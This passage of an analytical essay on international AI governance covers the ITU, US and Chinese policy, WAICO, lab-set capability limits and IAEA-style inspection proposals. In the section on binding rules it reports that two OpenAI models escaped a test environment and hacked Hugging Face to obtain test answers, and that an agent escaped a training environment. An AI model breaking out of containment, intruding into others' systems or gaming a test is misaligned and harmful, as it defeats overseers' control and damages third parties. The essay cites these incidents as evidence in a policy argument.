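Unlike the IGF, the ITU can make decisions, and its member states make them. Its highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years and met in Doha in November 2026. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They agreed to support the development of international AI standards, promote "secure and interoperable" uses of AI and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*).

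The United States had wanted to limit this work. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, it proposed changing the ITU's 2022 resolution on AI to prohibit work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout. The resolution had begun partly as a joint American and Canadian proposal. The priorities Gibson lists don't include AI regulation or ethics. The Americans may have got some of what they wanted, or the ITU may just have kept to its usual technical work.

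The outcome for internet governance is just as unclear. Some states had proposed giving the ITU more say over domain name security, internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks, and some wanted to reopen the telecommunications treaty that divided governments in 2012. The Internet Society opposed both ideas. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to the proposals, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. The IETF, by comparison, publishes minutes even for sessions that reach no decision.

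The ITU may influence AI more through standards than through resolutions. In March 2025 it adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a testing system. Chinese participants also lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines. Arnaud Taddei of the American chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised. If governments write the ITU's voluntary standards into law, whoever designs a benchmark will have some power over which models count as safe.

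The ITU has also shown how loosely people use the word "multistakeholder". In July 2026 it launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and ZTE. DENIC points out that the commission intends to promote a multistakeholder approach, yet it has no civil society members. Critics protested in an open letter that states and companies alone could not shape AI governance. The commission can't make rules, which limits the harm, but leaving out civil society defeats one of the main purposes of the multistakeholder model.

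### The United States

For two decades the United States was the most powerful supporter of multistakeholder internet governance. At first it also worked with other governments on AI. It signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and in March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

The Trump administration reversed this policy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's AI Act and opposed restrictions on American technology companies. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated this position in New Delhi in February 2026, saying AI could not flourish under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according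 to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still signed the New Delhi summit's very general declaration, so it accepts some international statements on AI as long as they impose no obligations.

The clearest break came the same month, when the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026). Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She objected that the members had not been selected transparently, and said her government would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

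At the UN on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle a technology he called bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Secretary-General Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks.

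The American argument against the panel is weak, because the panel writes reports and can't dictate anything, and it includes two American scientists as well as two Chinese ones. The fear of authoritarian influence is more reasonable, as China's role in ITU standards suggests. But American absence strengthens that influence, because it leaves more of the drafting to the Chinese academy when the ITU writes a test for AI models.

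The United States also refused to sign the ITU's 2012 treaty, but it was then defending an alternative. Governments that disliked the ITU could point to ICANN and the IETF, where a Brazilian engineer or a Kenyan rights group could take part in decisions. For AI, Lovelace offered cooperation among "like-minded nations". The administration is defending the freedom of American companies and its own authority over them, and has not proposed an open institution in which others would share that authority.

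Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were going to the UN to ask for AI oversight in the same week that Trump denounced it. On internet governance, American companies and the American government were usually on the same side at the UN. A multistakeholder body for AI could now have the support of leading American developers but lack the consent of the government that regulates them.

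### China

China argues that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. In a June 2026 white paper summarised by DENIC, the Chinese government rejected isolation, exclusion and technology monopolies, and supported open-source AI and help for developing countries. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Many developing countries share this complaint. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, made a similar complaint when he warned the UN's scientific panel about the "silent colonialism" of five American corporations.

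China also has an interest in this position. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so an international norm against exclusion would help Chinese companies. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and the vote on the panel showed how isolated the United States can be there. UN-centred governance would give China's government a formal say over AI, but Chinese civil society would have only as much say as the government allowed. China's interest doesn't make the complaint about monopoly wrong, because a country that depends on foreign models has reason to want influence over them, whoever else benefits.

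On 16 July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its treaty, including Russia, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and Venezuela, and by the end of August it had 38 members, according to DENIC. No Western state has joined. WAICO's stated aims are to make AI safe, fair and beneficial to all and to help countries in the Global South develop AI infrastructure that they control.

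WAICO's status as a separate organisation is in tension with the claim that the UN should be the main channel. WAICO promises to follow the principles of the UN Charter, but Guterres, who spoke at the Shanghai conference, directed governments to the UN's own Dialogue as the place where every nation has a seat. Some commentators see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 25 states on technology supply chains.

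Money may explain more of WAICO's appeal. At WSIS+20, developing countries asked for new ways to finance digital infrastructure, the United States opposed them, and governments settled for an internal UN task force to study the gaps. WAICO's offer to help build data centres is therefore attractive to developing countries. Whether it will deliver much is still unknown.

WAICO's treaty gives companies, engineers and civil society no role. A rights group that disliked an ICANN decision could look for allies in the Empowered Community, and at the Global Dialogue it could at least ask to speak. At WAICO it would have to persuade its own government. Brazil was among the first to sign the treaty, although at NETmundial in 2014 it had governments take speaking turns in the same rotation as everyone else.

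## Whether advanced AI needs binding rules and inspection

Neither ICANN nor the UN's Global Dialogue could stop a company from training a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates think some institution should be able to. They argue that frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, could cause severe harm across borders. Companies and states can gain by breaking voluntary rules against taking that risk, and open forums can't detect or punish violations. The advocates therefore want international rules that legally bind states, with compliance verified through inspections or technical means.

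### How well the argument holds up

Recent evidence supports the claim about harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and hacking is already illegal, as sceptics can point out. But OpenAI didn't connect the activity to its own testing until days later, and a more capable model could do far more damage in that time, possibly in countries whose courts can't reach its developer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that national regulation may not protect even the country that adopts it,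 because products and accidents cross borders. This evidence doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, as some advocates fear, but the case for binding rules doesn't depend on that.

The usual objection to the claim about incentives is that companies have their own reasons to be careful. A developer that loses control of a model may lose customers, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training environment. But many people inside the companies don't trust these incentives. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international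 effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development deliberately, but didn't call for a pause or a treaty.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All the labs might prefer everyone to slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. In September Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down if they recognised a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models within a week of their first calls for pacing. The releases broke no promise, because nobody had agreed on a limit.

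The claim about detection has weakened. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice a breach without any treaty. However, a company can withdraw voluntary access, and the companies most likely to cheat are the least likely to offer it. Amodei seems to accept this, because his November sequel includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

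### Limits that the labs set themselves

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way for the labs to coordinate. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

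Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

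Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also explained that loss is a poor limit by itself because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for good answers. A lab held back on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index in his post, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

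A cap might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among publicly downloadable reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If the leading closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts we can assume they do.

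Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. A body like the IETF could help by specifying a common test. Someone would have to keep the test text secret, because a lab that trained on it would get a misleadingly good score, and the labs would have to trust whoever kept it. But a common test would only measure whether a lab has reached the limit. The labs' proposal would still lack the market pressure behind IETF standards, since a company that ignores a capability limit may end up with the best model.

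### How nuclear inspection works

Advocates of a binding regime usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the IAEA check. Each state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors compare these accounts with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras that record between visits. Their goal can be quite precise because a state needs roughly eight kilograms of plutonium for one bomb. The agency tries to detect the loss of that amount in time for other countries to respond.

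If the accounts don't match, the agency asks for an explanation and more access. Its 35-country board can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 1992 IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it declared. North Korea refused further access, and the board referred the case in 1993. After a decade of negotiations the country left the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the breach but couldn't stop it. In Iraq they missed a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, largely because they were checking what Iraq had declared. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, but each state has to accept it separately.

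Some forms of inspection would work for AI. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so an agency could count chips as they leave the factory and track who owns them. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. A developer could declare a training run in advance, and inspectors could compare the declaration with records from the chips.

Inspection is difficult because the same chips can answer customers' questions and train new models. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because it also involves running a model repeatedly. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, which would give them access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Developers might also avoid inspection by spreading a training run over scattered hardware instead of using large data centres. Once training is over, the dangerous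 material is a file, which is easy to copy.

The nuclear treaty also lets five states keep their weapons and accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI treaty with the same exemption for the leading powers would spare the United States and China mandatory inspections, even though the most capable models come from those two countries. Cold War arms control between Washington and Moscow is a better precedent, because each side accepted limits on its own weapons and inspections of them. Amodei uses that comparison too, noting that caps on missiles limited potential destruction while each country kept its deterrent.

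### Proposals for an AI agency

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects, and António Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. Even with such an authority, OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted it didn't know how to design such a process. The UN's Advisory Body was more cautious in 2024 and left an agency for later.

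The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes a less permanent measure, a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

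Amodei has since ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI systems that build their own successors. Working in this order is more promising than starting with a full halt, although the easiest agreement would do the least about the race.

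Critics object that software is easy to copy, so treaty controls that apply only after training may come too late. This is a good reason to check chips and training runs instead of finished models, but those checks can't control models that people have already released. Critics also argue that AI has too many ordinary uses for an arms-control regime. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and the IAEA does much of its work in power stations. Rules that cover only training runs above a high size threshold could spare nearly all AI users and developers, though governments would have to lower the threshold if smaller runs became dangerous.

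The great powers' refusal is a more serious obstacle. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and the Internet Governance Project doubts that rival states would ever open their data centres to each other. But Washington is willing to impose controls itself. In mid-2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. It might accept a narrow deal with China that protected the US lead. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That is plausible only if each side can verify that the other has slowed down too.

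Some people who accept the danger still worry about giving one institution so much power. An agency that could stop any large training run could favour some countries' companies or become a target for spies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a central body gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure. They add that many separate bodies have a similar weakness, because powerful actors have the resources to send people to all of them. Narrow powers and a fixed expiry date would reduce the risk of abuse, but may also leave the agency too weak to do its job.

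### A company that breaks the limit

Suppose governments agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model until monitoring improves, and a company then secretly uses three times the limit.

ICANN couldn't enforce rules on AI developers, because training a model doesn't depend on domain names. A body built like ICANN would need control over something that developers can't do without, and chips are the best candidate. Chipmakers and cloud providers could sign contracts to supply only accredited developers, and the body could withdraw accreditation from a developer that broke the rules. That would hurt a developer that needed more chips the following year, but it wouldn't take away the chips or the model it already had. Suppliers would also probably refuse to sign such contracts unless governments made them.

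Before the breach, engineers in an IETF for AI could have agreed on how to count the computing in a training run and what records the chips should keep. Without such a standard, the company could argue that it had never exceeded the limit. But the IETF has no inspectors to read the records and no penalty for falsifying them.

At the IGF, a former employee could describe the breach to an audience that included journalists and officials. The company could send a representative to the same session to say it takes safety seriously. The forum could still have some effect, because publicity might frighten investors or prompt a national regulator to investigate, but only if someone discovered the breach first.

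Inspectors from an IAEA-style agency might notice that the company had used its chips more than it declared. They could demand its records, interview staff and report to the agency's board. The Security Council might impose sanctions if the company were in a small country, but the American or Chinese government could veto sanctions against its own companies. Other states would still have evidence of the breach, and could cut off supplies or abandon their own restraint.

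The agency would also have to be fast. A training run can finish within months, whereas the North Korean case lasted years. Periodic visits would be too slow, so the agency would need to monitor continuously and have the power to suspend a run while it investigated. If the company had already finished the model, the agency could order it to delete the file but could never be certain that no copy remained. The company's own government would be much better placed to intervene quickly, so a treaty would need to require strong national regulators as well as international inspectors.

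### Who assesses the science

Governments also need to know which capabilities are dangerous enough to limit. A body that only assesses evidence needs no power over companies, so it is much easier to create than one that inspects them. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and people have continued to call for an "IPCC for AI", modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Two bodies now do similar work.

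| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments elect a bureau, which selects authors from nominations | The British government chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the writers; some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
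| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The chair and writers decide | The panel decides |
| How often it reports | A full assessment every five to eight years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year |

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the IPCC's findings later, but it also lets each of them soften the wording. The whole process is also far too slow for AI. The IPCC's last assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Its writers can follow the evidence without bargaining over sentences, but governments that had little part in the work can more easily ignore it.

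The UN panel tries to combine speed with the legitimacy of a vote by nearly all countries. Its members delivered their first report in July 2026, five months after their appointment, which is very quick by UN standards. The Assembly asked for reports that inform policy but don't prescribe it. The American objection to how the members were selected deserves more attention than the charge of overreach. The Secretary-General draws up a single list, and no more than two members may share a nationality. This limit helps countries that other AI bodies leave out, but it also leaves the two countries with the leading developers with only four of the 40 seats between them.

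The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, and the panel can't make companies show it anything. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, which a panel that reviews published research could not have assessed. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might see such a model. An agreement to pass their findings to the UN panel and Bengio's team would help the science more than further argument over who sits on the panel. The two groups could also divide the work, with Bengio's writers concentrating on technical risks and the UN panel on what those risks mean for countries that don't build frontier models.

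### Matching institutions to jobs

Academics who compare these models mostly recommend different institutions for different jobs. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe four: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint laboratory to do safety research. They think companies and civil society could help run some of these. In their scheme, monitoring and control of inputs such as chips matter most for managing rivalry between states, and do nothing to spread the benefits of AI. A developing country that wants computing power therefore has little reason to join an inspection treaty unless it gets something in return, as non-nuclear states were promised help with civilian nuclear power.

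They also name precedents less intrusive than the IAEA. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It reviews countries and publishes a list of those with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. Robert Trager, a co-author, and others later suggested a similar system for AI. An international body would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and members would refuse to sell chips to the rest or buy products made with their AI. This would give countries a commercial reason to comply, much as registrars comply with ICANN to keep selling domain names. The system would work badly against a country that makes its own chips and has a large home market, as China increasingly does.

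Cihon and colleagues are more doubtful about building a large institution. They point out that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Stricter rules also tend to drive countries away. But scattered institutions can work against each other. For years, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that made global warming worse. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and advise watching whether the existing bodies organise themselves.

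Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, are more optimistic about fragmentation. Their distributed network of forums would probably suit research and technical standards, but a limit on training is different because a developer can move to a country that doesn't enforce it. A treaty on training limits might be one part of their network, but that part would need inspectors and penalties that the others can do without. Their view that a global regulator is premature is also less reassuring than it was in 2025, because a treaty could take years to negotiate and the companies now think they may be close to automating AI research. Governments can begin work on verification before they agree on any limit, which is roughly what the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for.
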